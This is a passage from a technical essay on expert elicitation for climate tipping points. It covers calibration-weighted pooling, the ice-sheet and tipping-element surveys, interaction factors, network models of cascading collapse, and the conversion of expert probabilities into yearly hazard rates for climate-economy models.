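Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score over the questions. An expert with 0.10 for calibration and 1.5 for information gets 0.15, and one with 0.50 and 0.9 gets 0.45, so their weights are a quarter and three quarters. A third expert with very narrow ranges might have an information score of 3, but if her calibration score is 0.0001, her weight is negligible. Information scores usually vary by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several powers of ten,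 so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Finally, the analyst sets a cut-off and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score lies below it. The cut-off is needed so that, in the long run, experts earn the most weight by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't fix its value. Analysts commonly choose it by removing the lowest-scoring expert, recomputing the combined forecast, scoring that forecast on the test questions as if it came from a person, and repeating until they find the best combination.

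### The ice-sheet experts

Among climate researchers, Bamber and colleagues have come closest to testing tipping-point experts this way, in their 2018 elicitation on ice sheets. They held two-day workshops in Washington, with 13 experts, and near London, with nine. Participants discussed the questions together but answered alone. They estimated snowfall, melt runoff and ice discharge in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates up to 2300, under two scenarios in which warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above the pre-industrial level. They also answered 16 test questions. On the second day the team showed them preliminary results, and few changed their answers.

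*Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. The calibration scores of the other 20, listed in its supplement, ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million, though all 20 were active researchers on the subject. Only the eight who scored above 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from London, received any weight. The two best calibrated together received 58 percent of the weight.

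The optimal cut-off, about 0.40, would have left only two experts, both from Washington. The team instead chose 0.01 to keep experts from both workshops. That was reasonable, but it means the cut-off was not based on the scores alone.

| Combination | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, weighted by performance | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Best two experts, weighted by performance | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
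| All experts, weighted equally | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The equal-weight combination wasn't badly calibrated. Its main fault was that its 90 percent ranges were roughly twice as wide as those of the best two experts.

The weights made less difference to the forecast than to the scores. For 5 °C of warming, the eight experts' weighted median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2100 was 43 cm, with a 95th percentile of 170 cm. Equal weights for the same eight gave 46 and 179 cm. The 95th percentiles differed more for 2200, at 735 cm with the original weights and 844 cm with equal weights. This comparison understates the effect of testing because it leaves out the 12 experts whom the test had already excluded. The published headline figures for 2100 add the rate of ice loss observed from 2000 to 2010. Their medians are 26 cm at 2 °C and 51 cm at 5 °C, with 95th percentiles of 81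 and 178 cm.

The cut-off mattered more than the weights, at least for the worst cases. For the Washington panel alone at 5 °C, replacing the 0.01 cut-off with the optimal one raised the median for 2200 only from 112 to 118 cm but lowered the 95 percent value from 769 to 505 cm. A planner preparing for the worst cases would want to know which 95 percent value is more reliable, but a test of 16 questions can hardly settle this. If an expert's 95 percent values are accurate, on average fewer than one of the 16 true answers should exceed them, so the test provides very little evidence about a panel's extreme estimates.

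### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that used the method, with about 320 experts. Only 87 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Even the worst equal-weight combination of a panel scored 0.04. Individual experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, and combining the ranges of several experts who are wrong in different directions produces a wider one.

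Weighting by performance seems to do better still, with a higher combined score than equal weighting in 31 of the 33 studies. But this comparison uses the same questions that set the weights, which biases it towards performance weighting. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights.

Two 2008 papers, Robert Clemen's comment on Cooke's method and a study by Lin and Cheng, removed one test question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and scored the experts' combined judgement on the missing question. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her score and so gives her more weight on that question. The objection is sound for small sets of questions, where a single bad miss can change a score tenfold.

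Colson and Cooke's earlier *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) splits each study's questions into two groups in many different ways, using one group to set the experts' weights and the other to score the results. The performance-weighted combination did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about once in 1,500 tries. However, a small first group has too few questions to distinguish good experts from bad ones, and a small second group has too few to distinguish the two combinations. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the review, but he published the data from 45 earlier studies, which allowed other researchers to run their own tests.

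Performance weighting did best out of sample in panels whose top two experts were well calibrated. The number of experts, the number of questions and the choice between interviews and group sessions made no detectable difference. In about a fifth of the panels, no expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and an analyst can't know in advance whether a new panel will be one of them.

Weighting improved the scores, but in 13 of the 33 studies the weighted combination consisted of a single expert, usually because adding anyone else diluted the best answers. The same result in the 2005–06 survey would have reduced the 13 ranges on Greenland to one and hidden the disagreement that Kriegler and colleagues set out to record.

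### Does the skill carry over to tipping?

None of the 33 studies has observations of the quantities its experts were brought in to estimate, and only two of the 45 earlier studies do. This is expected, since analysts turn to experts when data are missing. The Great Lakes team, for example, wanted to know what the region's fisheries would be worth if the canal system that let in ocean-going ships had never opened, which nobody will ever observe. So the evidence that good scores on test questions predict good answers to other questions comes from other test questions.

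For tipping points, the test questions are further from the judgements they are meant to check. They ask for quantities that are known now or will be within a few years, but an economist needs the probability of an event that may be a century or more away. An ice specialist who knows how much Greenland's annual melt varies has shown knowledge of the ice sheet in its present state, but whether it has a threshold at 1.5 or 3 °C depends on behaviour that no instrument has recorded.

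The tests could still be useful, because overconfidence probably depends more on the person than on the topic. Someone whose ranges miss the truth six times out of ten on familiar questions is unlikely to become cautious when asked about the year 2200. I expect a poor score to be a better reason to distrust an expert's tipping probability than a good score is to trust it.

Bamber and colleagues' experts made some forecasts that we can check against measurements in 2050. They expected the ice sheets to add 10 cm to sea level by that year in the cooler scenario and 12 cm in the warmer one, with 90 percent ranges of 1 to 27 cm and 1 to 38 cm. But a correct forecast for 2050 would not confirm the 7.5 metres that the same experts allow for by 2200 at 5 °C, because most of that rise would come from instabilities in Antarctica that may have hardly begun by then.

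Kriegler and colleagues didn't score their experts. According to Lam and Majszak, their reason was that no single method of assigning weights is well justified. Kriegler's group started from equal weights and let them vary by up to 50 percent, by up to 100 percent, and without limit. In a panel of ten, an expert's weight could then run from 0.05 to 0.15, from 0 to 0.2, or from 0 to 1. This let them see how much the result depended on the weights without deciding which experts deserved more.

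Cooke's method was well over a decade old by 2005, so the team's position was a judgement about its merits. The later cross-validation counts against that judgement where experts estimate quantities. The team's caution still looks right for tipping points, the survey's subject, because there is no evidence on whether skill at estimating melt rates predicts skill at judging thresholds, and the wrong weights could have left the best-informed people with little or no influence. Colson and Cooke themselves warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't believe the test questions are relevant.

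Reputation isn't a good substitute for scoring experts on test questions. In six panels that Mark Burgman and colleagues examined, experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance on test questions. Cooke and two co-authors found that weighting experts by their citations could produce combined judgements with unacceptably poor calibration.

### Trusting judgement without a track record

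If nobody can check the forecasts, the case for relying on them needs another basis, and Majszak and Jebeile (2023), in *Expert judgment in climate science*, look for it in the experts themselves. They describe an expert's judgement as a combination of textbook knowledge, intuition, personal values and tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from long practice. Much of this can't be written down, so an outsider can't retrace how a glaciologist arrived at a probability of 0.3.

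Majszak and Jebeile note that scientists trust large computer simulations and many experiments even though these have the same problem. Scientists tune a model to known data and check an instrument against a known quantity, and Cooke's calibration score is the equivalent for a person. They also look for agreement between independent models or instruments, and agreement between independent experts serves the same purpose.

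Majszak and Jebeile see expert judgement as more than a last resort for cases where nothing better exists. They argue that competence keeps an expert's judgement within what is physically possible, and that intuition gained from experience lets the expert go beyond the existing evidence. They also argue by induction that someone whose judgements have often succeeded is more likely to succeed again.

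The argument about competence is convincing up to a point. A trained oceanographer won't propose a mechanism that breaks the conservation of salt, so competence can rule out impossible answers, but it doesn't show which of the remaining answers is right. The 11 interviewees who gave probabilities of collapse were all competent in this sense, and at 4 °C their answers ran from zero to about 60 percent. The 320 experts in Colson and Cooke's review also had strong credentials, and most of them were poorly calibrated.

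The induction relies on past successes, but Majszak and Jebeile use "successful" in an unusual way. For them, a judgement succeeds if it answers the question at hand in line with the expert's current knowledge, even if it isn't true. By that standard, the oceanographer who says 0.05 and the one who says 0.6 can both have an unbroken record of success, so a government can't use their records to choose between them. Majszak and Jebeile's view supports consulting such experts, and not treating them as interchangeable, more strongly than it supports any particular number.

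Lam and Majszak judge expert claims by the procedure that produced them as well as by the person who made them. They think that claims from a structured elicitation like the 2005–06 survey deserve more trust than claims from a small group of scientists, such as the idea of a single threshold for the whole planet. They cite a 2021 study of how tipping elements affect one another, which found that later literature supported and refined the survey's results. This check is useful but limited, because the later literature consists of models and arguments rather than observed outcomes, and scientists may have reached compatible views partly because they had read the survey. Lam and Majszak also say that a structured procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be justified, and that old judgements need updating.

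### Counting the false alarms

Researchers who develop statistical early warnings of tipping have faced the same testing problem, and one of their findings also applies to expert judgements. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that counting how often a warning signal came before known cases of tipping, such as past collapses in geological records, overstates the signal's skill, because the count leaves out how often the signal appears when no tipping follows. This mistake is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence.

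In a hypothetical example, a signal appears before nine of ten simulated collapses, and also in three of ten simulations that never collapse. A test on the collapses alone would give it a success rate of 90 percent. Informedness also accounts for false alarms. It is the share of collapses detected plus the share of simulations without a collapse in which no signal appears, minus one. It is zero for guesswork and one for a perfect signal, and here it is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

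Even that isn't the probability that the real system will tip after a warning. If p is the probability of tipping before anyone looked at the signal, Bayes' theorem gives

P(tips | warning) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)]

With p = 0.1 the result is 0.25, and with p = 0.5 it is 0.75. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest taking p from model simulations, evidence from past climates or expert elicitation. A statistical warning can therefore revise an expert's probability, but the calculation still requires a starting value.

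Testing a warning signal requires simulated or historical records, including some that tip and some that don't. Boers's 27 climate models, none of which showed the warning signal, are a partial test for false alarms. In principle, researchers could also test experts by showing them the early part of many simulated records and asking for the probability that each one tips by a given date. This would directly measure how well calibrated their tipping probabilities are, but only for tipping in models, and the experts might share the models' errors.

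The same error can distort reputations. A scientist who foresaw an abrupt change will look skilled if people remember only that forecast. The induction that Majszak and Jebeile recommend is therefore safe only if it also includes warnings of changes that did not happen.

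## Deciding whether and how to combine the judgements

If past forecasts can't show which expert to believe, an analyst with several probabilities for the same event can either keep them separate or merge them into one. Kriegler and colleagues thought that decision analysts couldn't use their survey without some merging. The usual formulas, called pooling rules, are simple, but they give different answers, and all have defects that matter for tipping points.

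### One number or many

Clemen and Winkler (1999) say that people consult several experts to obtain as much information as possible. An analyst who then uses only one expert's answer discards the rest of that information. Averaging the answers also lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The rules of probability give a more exact argument. Suppose one oceanographer gives a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation a probability of 0.05 and another gives it 0.60. The analyst believes that one of them understands the ocean correctly and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. The analyst's own probability must then be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325. The analyst should be willing to bet at that probability, even though neither oceanographer accepts it.

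The argument depends on the weights, which are the analyst's own probabilities that each expert is right. The analyst can't get these by counting how many experts hold each view. Zickfeld and colleagues warn that an outlier among their 12 interviewees may be correct and that those who closely agree may all be wrong. If two former students of the second oceanographer joined the panel and also said 0.60, the equal-weight average would rise from 0.325 to about 0.46, even though nobody had learned anything new about the Atlantic.

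David Keith, a co-author of the interview study, had already questioned the practice in a 1996 essay, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* One objection is that a combined number hides the disagreement, which may be an elicitation's most useful finding. A reader who sees only 0.325 has no reason to ask why one oceanographer is so much more worried than the other.

The interviewers still combined answers where they thought it helped the discussion, but the result can depend heavily on the rule used. They merged the experts' rankings of nine processes that drive the Atlantic circulation in two ways. They first sorted the processes by the number of first places, then by second places, and so on, which put the overflow of deep water from the Nordic Seas eighth. They then tried a points system that gave some credit for lower places and reduced the credit for ties, and the overflow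 came third. No expert had ranked it first, but all 12 had placed it between second and sixth. Heat exchange with the air and small-scale turbulence took the top two places under both rules.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.05 corresponds to odds of 1/19 and 0.60 to odds of 1.5. The pooled odds are

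P / (1 − P) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]^w₂ × … × [pₙ / (1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

For the two oceanographers with equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of (1/19 × 1.5), or 0.281, which converts to a probability of 0.281 / 1.281, or about 0.22. This logarithmic result is lower than the linear pool's 0.325 because odds of 19 to 1 against a collapse are a much stronger opinion than odds of 3 to 2 in favour.

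This sensitivity to strong opinions is a serious problem near zero. If any expert gives a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others think. Three of the 11 interviewees did so for a collapse this century, so the other eight answers would have had no effect. Even small changes near zero matter. Suppose four experts say 0.60 and a fifth says 0.01. The linear pool gives 0.482 and the logarithmic pool 0.36. If the fifth expert says 0.0001 instead, the linear pool falls only to 0.480, but the logarithmic pool halves to 0.18. Few people can tell whether they believe in one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so the result shouldn't depend so much on which they say.

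Kriegler's team compared both rules with several others, including one that the decision theorist Robert Nau based on bets, and found the linear pool the most robust against outliers. Robustness was a sensible criterion for a survey with so many lower probabilities of zero. The team acknowledged that both standard pools have theoretical limitations.

If an analyst combines experts' probabilities in a linear pool with fixed equal weights, the result can depend on whether the pooling comes before or after new evidence. Suppose two oceanographers put the probability that the Atlantic circulation will collapse at 0.05 and 0.60, and a new observation is four times as likely if it is going to collapse as if it isn't. Each oceanographer's odds should then rise fourfold, which raises their probabilities to 0.17 and 0.86, with an average of 0.52. But an analyst who had first pooled them at 0.325 and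 then updated would get 0.66. The logarithmic pool gives 0.53 in either order. The linear pool gives the same answer in either order only if the analyst also shifts weight toward the second oceanographer, whose forecast had implied a higher probability for the observation.

Neither rule can produce a probability above the highest individual answer, even when the combined evidence justifies one. Suppose two scientists both started at 0.1, and each found independent evidence that raised their probability to 0.6. Each scientist's odds rose from 1/9 to 1.5, a factor of 13.5. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds by 13.5 twice and arrive at a probability of 0.95, but both rules give 0.6. If the two had instead read the same paper, 0.6 would be right. Neither rule depends on where the experts' opinions came from, so the analyst has to find out.

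### When the weights are uncertain

The survey's participants gave ranges, so the team averaged the lower probabilities and the upper probabilities separately. With equal weights, the width of the pooled range is the average of the experts' own widths, so disagreement between the experts does not widen it. If one expert says exactly 0.05 and another exactly 0.60, the pooled range is the single value 0.325, as though the panel knew the probability precisely.

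Kriegler and colleagues called equal weights "not particularly defensible" and doubted that they were a good way to represent not knowing whom to trust. They also let the weights vary, but only among the core experts on each system, to find the smallest possible pooled lower probability and the largest possible pooled upper probability.

Suppose four experts give lower probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, and upper probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Equal weights are 0.25 each. If the weights can vary by 50 percent, each lies between 0.125 and 0.375. The smallest pooled lower probability comes from giving 0.375 to each of the two least worried experts and 0.125 to each of the other two:

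0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.05 + 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.50 = 0.106

If the weights can vary by 100 percent, each lies between 0 and 0.5, and the two least worried experts take all the weight.

| Freedom in the weights | Pooled lower probability | Pooled upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 50 percent | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 100 percent | 0.03 | 0.75 |

In a panel with an even number of members, the loosest of these rules amounts to averaging the judgements of the less worried half for the lower probability and those of the more worried half for the upper one. The pooled range therefore shows disagreement again, running from 0.05 to 0.60 for two experts who say exactly 0.05 and 0.60. This is a good way to calculate a lower probability for use in an argument with sceptics, because it already gives their view as much weight as the rule allows.

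However, the method can give extra weight only to sceptics who are on the panel. If two more experts whose lower probabilities were zero joined the four, the loosest rule would give zero instead of 0.03. The method addresses doubts about the relative quality of the experts, but not the survey's other weakness, that its participants were volunteers.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, question the assumption in most work on pooling that if each member of a group has a single probability, the group must have one too. They argue that this is not always appropriate, and they extend the mathematics of pooling to imprecise probabilities. On this view, if two experts give 0.05 and 0.60, their group opinion is a range, and an analyst doesn't need to invent a compromise. Some decision rules can use a range directly, so the demand for one number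 isn't always a good reason to pool.

### Pooling one event at a time

Combining judgements causes further trouble when the question concerns several events. Suppose two experts each consider two tipping events independent, so that learning about one would not change their opinion of the other. The first expert gives both events a probability of 0.1, and the second gives both 0.9. The first expert's probability of at least one event is then 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and the second's is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The average of these two probabilities is 0.59.

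An analyst could instead pool each event first, which gives 0.5 for both. Because both experts thought the events independent, the analyst might naturally assume the pooled events are too and calculate 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. The two answers differ by 16 percentage points, even though both calculations use the same experts, beliefs and weights.

The mistake is in assuming independence after pooling. The experts' average probability that both events occur is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, well above the 0.25 that independence would imply. To an analyst who doesn't know which expert to believe, the occurrence of one event is a sign that the pessimist was right, and that makes the other event more likely too. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, the excess over independence is

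w(1 − w) × (difference on the first event) × (difference on the second event)

which here is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It disappears only if the experts agree on one of the events or if one of them gets all the weight.

The logarithmic pool avoids this problem, but its result depends on which set of outcomes the analyst pools. If the analyst pools the experts' probabilities for the four possible outcomes (both events, only the first, only the second, neither), the events stay independent and the chance of at least one is 0.75. Pooling the experts' chances of at least one event, 0.19 and 0.99, gives 0.83 instead. The linear pool gives 0.59 either way.

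For some questions, the order of the steps doesn't matter. The expected number of events is 0.2 for the first expert and 1.8 for the second, which average 1.0, and the pooled probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1.0. Event-by-event pooling is therefore harmless if the damages from the events add up. It becomes risky when the analyst needs the chance of at least one event or of several together, and it is then safer to carry each expert's beliefs through the whole calculation and average at the end.

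Kriegler's team couldn't do that, because they had encouraged participants to stay within their own fields, so a Greenland specialist might have given no opinion on the Amazon. Nobody knows whether the experts who worried most about the ice would also have worried most about the forest.

### At least one of five

The headline result of the survey is nevertheless the probability that at least one of the five main events will be triggered. To calculate it, the team needed to know how the events affect one another, so they asked participants whether learning that one event had been triggered would change their probability of another being triggered later. For 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of events, a majority of respondents expected some effect. In seven of those 12, the majority thought the earlier event would make the later one more likely.

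Participants also put numbers on these effects, as a factor by which the probability would change:

PF = P(B, given that A has already been triggered) / P(B)

According to later work that uses the survey, the factor was as high as 10 for the effect of Greenland's melting on the Atlantic circulation, since the meltwater would dilute the circulation's northern waters. It was as low as 0.1 for the reverse effect, because a weaker circulation would cool Greenland.

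The team's way of combining these factors is open to question because, for each pair, the published range covers only the experts who agreed with the majority about the direction of the effect. If six experts expected an increase and three a decrease, the range would leave out the three. This looks like the voting that Zickfeld and colleagues rejected. The ranges always include 1, meaning no effect, which limits the harm. For two of the links, from El Niño to West Antarctica and from the Atlantic to the Amazon, only one or two experts described a mechanism.

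For two events, the calculation is short if we assume that A, if it happens, comes first:

P(at least one) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × PF × P(B)

The last term is the probability that both events happen, which the sum of the first two terms would otherwise count twice. If each event has a probability of 0.2, the probability of at least one is 0.36 with a factor of 1 and 0.32 with a factor of 2. A dangerous interaction therefore makes it *less* likely that at least one event happens, because an expert's 0.2 for B already includes the cases in which A triggers B. With a stronger interaction, more of B's probability falls in futures where A also happens. Raising the factor from 1 to 2 increases the probability of both events from 0.04 to 0.08, which matters more to anyone worried about several disasters at once.

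The factors also have an upper limit, since a factor of 10 for an event with a probability of 0.2 would imply an impossible probability of 2. The factor has to shrink as warming makes an event more likely, but the team asked for only one range for all three levels of warming, to keep the questionnaire manageable. They examined the consequences in a supplement to the paper.

With five events, the formula alternates between adding and subtracting:

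P(at least one) = (sum over single events) − (sum over pairs) + (sum over threes) − (sum over fours) + P(all five)

The factors determine the probability of each pair of events happening together, but not of three or more. Suppose all five events have a probability of 0.1 and all factors are 2. The single probabilities add up to 0.5, and the ten pairs, at 0.02 each, add up to 0.2. If no three events ever happen together, the probability of at least one event is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. If events coincide only when all five do, it is 0.42. The experts' answers therefore limit this probability only to a range, even before the analyst allows for ranges in the single probabilities and the factors.

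These are the lower ends of the ranges that the team obtained, with warming measured from 2000.

| Warming | Equal weights | Weights free to vary by 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper ends were too high to be useful, at 0.86 with equal weights and low warming and about 1 in all other cases. The figures the team chose for the paper's summary, 0.16 and 0.56, are therefore lower bounds. Reading 0.16 as a 16 percent chance of tipping would be a mistake, because the same calculation for 2–4 °C allows any probability from 0.16 to about 1.

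The team also tested whether pooling event by event had distorted the result. They chose one core expert's answers for each event, calculated the probability range for at least one event occurring, and repeated this for a sample of possible combinations. The pooled range with the loosest weights contained at least 96 percent of the resulting ranges. This is a good check because some combinations draw mostly on worried experts and others mostly on sceptics. The equal-weight bounds, 0.36 and 0.69, lack this support and are best left out of any argument that needs a cautious number.

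The cautious method still gives 0.16 because small probabilities add up quickly. Five independent events with a probability of 0.034 each would give about the same result. The result also depends on which events are on the list. El Niño was one of the five, although it probably isn't a tipping element. Removing it can only lower the chance that at least one event happens, but the paper gives no figure for the other four.

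The probability that at least one system tips also gives very different futures equal weight. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) uses this measure of tipping risk for four systems: the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and the two ice sheets. The researchers ran a simple model with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions for each temperature path, and counted the runs in which at least one system had tipped. A run that lost only the West Antarctic ice sheet counted as much as one that lost all four systems. Like other shares of model runs, the resulting percentage is a probability only to the extent that the sampled parameter values express somebody's beliefs.

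### A network of nine systems

Most later models of interacting tipping elements have drawn on the factors from the 2005–06 survey. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026) uses them in a model that tracks probabilities directly and covers the survey's five systems plus coral reefs, Arctic winter sea ice, permafrost and the West African monsoon.

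In the model, each system is either intact or degraded. An intact system has a chance of collapsing each year, which is the product of two numbers:

chance per year = [1 / (τ + 1)] × [1 / (1 + exp(−β(T − T*)))]

Here τ is the number of years a collapse takes, T is global warming, T* is the best estimate of the system's threshold and β sets how sharply the risk rises around T*. The modellers chose β so that the second number is 0.5 at T* and 0.001 at the lowest threshold in the literature. For the Atlantic circulation, τ is 50 years, T* is 4 °C and the lowest threshold is 1.4 °C. At 3 °C the second number is 0.066, and dividing it by τ gives a chance of collapse of about 0.13 percent a year.

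Interactions then change this chance. If Dⱼ is the probability that system j has already degraded, the modellers multiply the yearly chance by

(1 + Σ aⱼDⱼ) / (1 + Σ bⱼDⱼ)

where the sum on top runs over the systems that make a collapse more likely and the sum below over those that make it less likely. The strengths a and b come from the experts' factors, so a factor of 0.1 becomes a strength of 10 in the lower sum.

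A 2024 literature review led by Nico Wunderling, one of the three modellers, supplied the list of interactions but described most of their strengths only in words such as "strong" or "moderate". Bara and colleagues converted these words to numbers using interactions that both the survey and the review had assessed. For example, the survey's value for the effect of the Atlantic on Greenland was 0.1 and the review called the effect strong, so they took "strong" to mean a factor of up to 10 in either direction. They dropped two of the review's 19 interactions because neither the direction nor the strength was clear. For the other 17, they ran the model with 500 sets of values drawn at random from the plausible ranges.

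Some of the results for 2100 appear below. Each is the median over the 500 sets.

| System | Threshold | Time to collapse (years) | Middle emissions | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 10 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Atlantic circulation | 4 °C | 50 | 2% | 17% | 37% |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 100 | 0.7% | 15% | 28% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 2,000 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
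| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The low figures for the ice sheets count only completed losses, whereas the survey asked whether loss would be triggered. In the same model, the probability of losing each ice sheet is above 90 percent if warming stays between 1.5 and 2 °C for thousands of years.

The interactions made most systems more likely to collapse, and at a constant 3 °C they raised the long-run risk of collapse for the Atlantic circulation by about 30 percentage points. But a collapsed Atlantic circulation cools the north, which protects Greenland and the Arctic sea ice. Greenland's long-run risk falls as warming increases from about 1.7 to 4 °C. These effects largely offset each other, and Bara and colleagues describe the net effect on total risk as "somewhat weak". Before 2100, the interactions had little influence on most systems.

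This finding differs from the survey's because the two calculations treat interactions differently. The survey's participants gave overall probabilities that already included knock-on effects. The network model starts each system with a probability based on temperature alone, then adds the interactions. If the published thresholds already allow for some influence from other systems, the model counts that influence twice.

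The experts estimated how much an earlier event would change the overall probability of a later one, but the model also departs from their answers by applying the factors to the chance per year. A chance of 0.5 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over 200 years, and doubling the yearly chance raises this only to 87 percent. Applying the factor to the yearly chance keeps the total from exceeding 100 percent, but it gives the factor a weaker effect on a likely event than the experts' answer would imply if taken literally. The formula partly offsets this, because with one degraded neighbour a factor of 2 gives 1 + 2, which triples the yearly chance.

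Drawing the factors at random from a uniform distribution is also the kind of step that Kriegler and colleagues rejected when they chose ranges instead of second-order probabilities. Bara and colleagues defend the uniform distribution on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond the range itself. They publish the spread of results along with the averages, which keeps some of the uncertainty visible, but a reader who uses only the average is relying on a single set of beliefs that no expert stated.

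### How far to trust the interactions

Other assumptions can matter more than the interactions. The model uses the older estimate of 4 °C for the Atlantic circulation's threshold. If the threshold were 2.5 °C, as van Westen's group found for fast warming, and the curve kept its shape, the yearly chance of collapse at 3 °C would be about 12 times higher, roughly the increase that one of the strongest interactions could cause.

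The long-run figures above 90 percent also follow largely from an assumption about recovery. Almost no data exist on how long degraded systems take to recover, so the modellers assumed that recovery takes ten times as long as collapse. A system far above its threshold, with no interactions, is then degraded about 91 percent of the time (10/11) in the long run. If recovery took 100 times as long as collapse, the figure would be 99 percent. The modellers also assumed that recovery doesn't depend on temperature, and acknowledge that this could affect the long-run results more than all the interactions do.

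Gideon Futerman, who refereed the 2025 preprint of *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, asked how far its conclusions depended on such uncertain values. He also pointed out that the model treats each system as either intact or degraded, although real systems pass through stages in between and may begin to interact early. This matters most for Greenland. Meltwater from a shrinking ice sheet reaches the Atlantic long before the ice has gone, but in the model Greenland's effect on the Atlantic grows only with the probability that the ice sheet has collapsed, which is still below 1 percent in 2100. The modelled effect of interactions this century may therefore be small partly because of how the modellers defined the two states.

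Futerman's broader objection is that the gaps in knowledge that lead scientists to use elicitation also make the experts' answers less reliable. This objection is stronger for interactions than for single systems. Ice specialists have studied Greenland, but few people have studied how the collapse of one system would affect another, and the survey sometimes had only a handful of answers for a pair of systems.

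Simulation may eventually replace some of these judgements. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra (2026), in *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon*, studied a link whose direction the survey's experts had been unsure of. If the Atlantic circulation collapsed, the tropical rain belt would probably move south, making the northern Amazon drier and the southern Amazon wetter. The researchers joined a five-box model of the Atlantic, similar to Stommel's two tanks, to a model of tree cover that depends on rainfall, drought and fire. They used a full climate model to relate rainfall to the strength of the circulation.

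Collapses are rare in such a model, so they used an algorithm that repeatedly discards the runs that have made the least progress toward a collapse and replaces them with copies that branch off from more advanced runs. Multiplying the shares of runs that survive each round gives the probability. If 90 of 100 runs survive each round and it takes 40 rounds before all the runs reach a collapse, the estimate is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent.

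They found that in northwestern Brazil, a change from rainforest to degraded forest within 200 years was very unlikely and could happen only after an Atlantic collapse, which would dry the region enough for extreme wildfires. This result shows why a factor should be reported with the probabilities. If B can happen only after A, the factor PF equals 1 / P(A). With a 1 percent chance of an Atlantic collapse, the factor would be 100, even though the risk to the forest would be below 1 percent. Their simulations included only random variations in the fresh water reaching the Atlantic, with no warming, and counted temporary shutdowns as collapses. The researchers don't give the probability of this cascade in a warming world, but a team could check the mechanism behind their number step by step, which isn't possible with a factor that an expert chose from experience.

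## Turning a judgement into an input for a climate-economy model

An economist can't put one expert's probability, or a pooled one, straight into a climate-economy model. The expert gives the chance that tipping will start by 2100 if the planet warms by, say, 4 °C. The model advances one year at a time and needs the chance of tipping in each year, given that year's temperature.

### Why the model needs a yearly chance

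*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) adds a random tipping event to Nordhaus's DICE model. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions. The planner can't predict when tipping will start, but sees when it does and can then change course. The computer finds the best decisions by working backward from 600 years ahead, comparing the planner's options for each year under many combinations of capital, carbon, temperature and tipping damage.

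The planner's decisions change the temperature, and the temperature changes the risk. A probability of 50 percent by 2100 at 4 °C describes the risk along only one warming path. It doesn't give the probability for 2.5 °C of warming, for 2060, or for the century after 2100. Spreading the 50 percent evenly over the century, at half a percent a year, would make the risk the same in 2005 as in 2095 regardless of temperature, so emission cuts couldn't reduce it.

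The model needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that tipping starts if it hasn't already, and this rate has to depend on temperature. Cai and colleagues found no study in which climate scientists had estimated these yearly chances, so they derived them from experts' probabilities for 2100. They give the planner in their model the experts' beliefs, arguing that the lack of precise physical knowledge isn't an obstacle because a government deciding today has to act on today's beliefs.

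### The conversion

The conversion takes two assumptions. The first is that the hazard rate is proportional to warming since 2000:

h(t) = λ × T(t)

where T(t) is the warming in year t and λ, the hazard rate parameter, is the yearly chance that each degree adds. The second is that an expert who gives a probability for a warming of ΔT by 2100 imagines the temperature rising in a straight line for 100 years.

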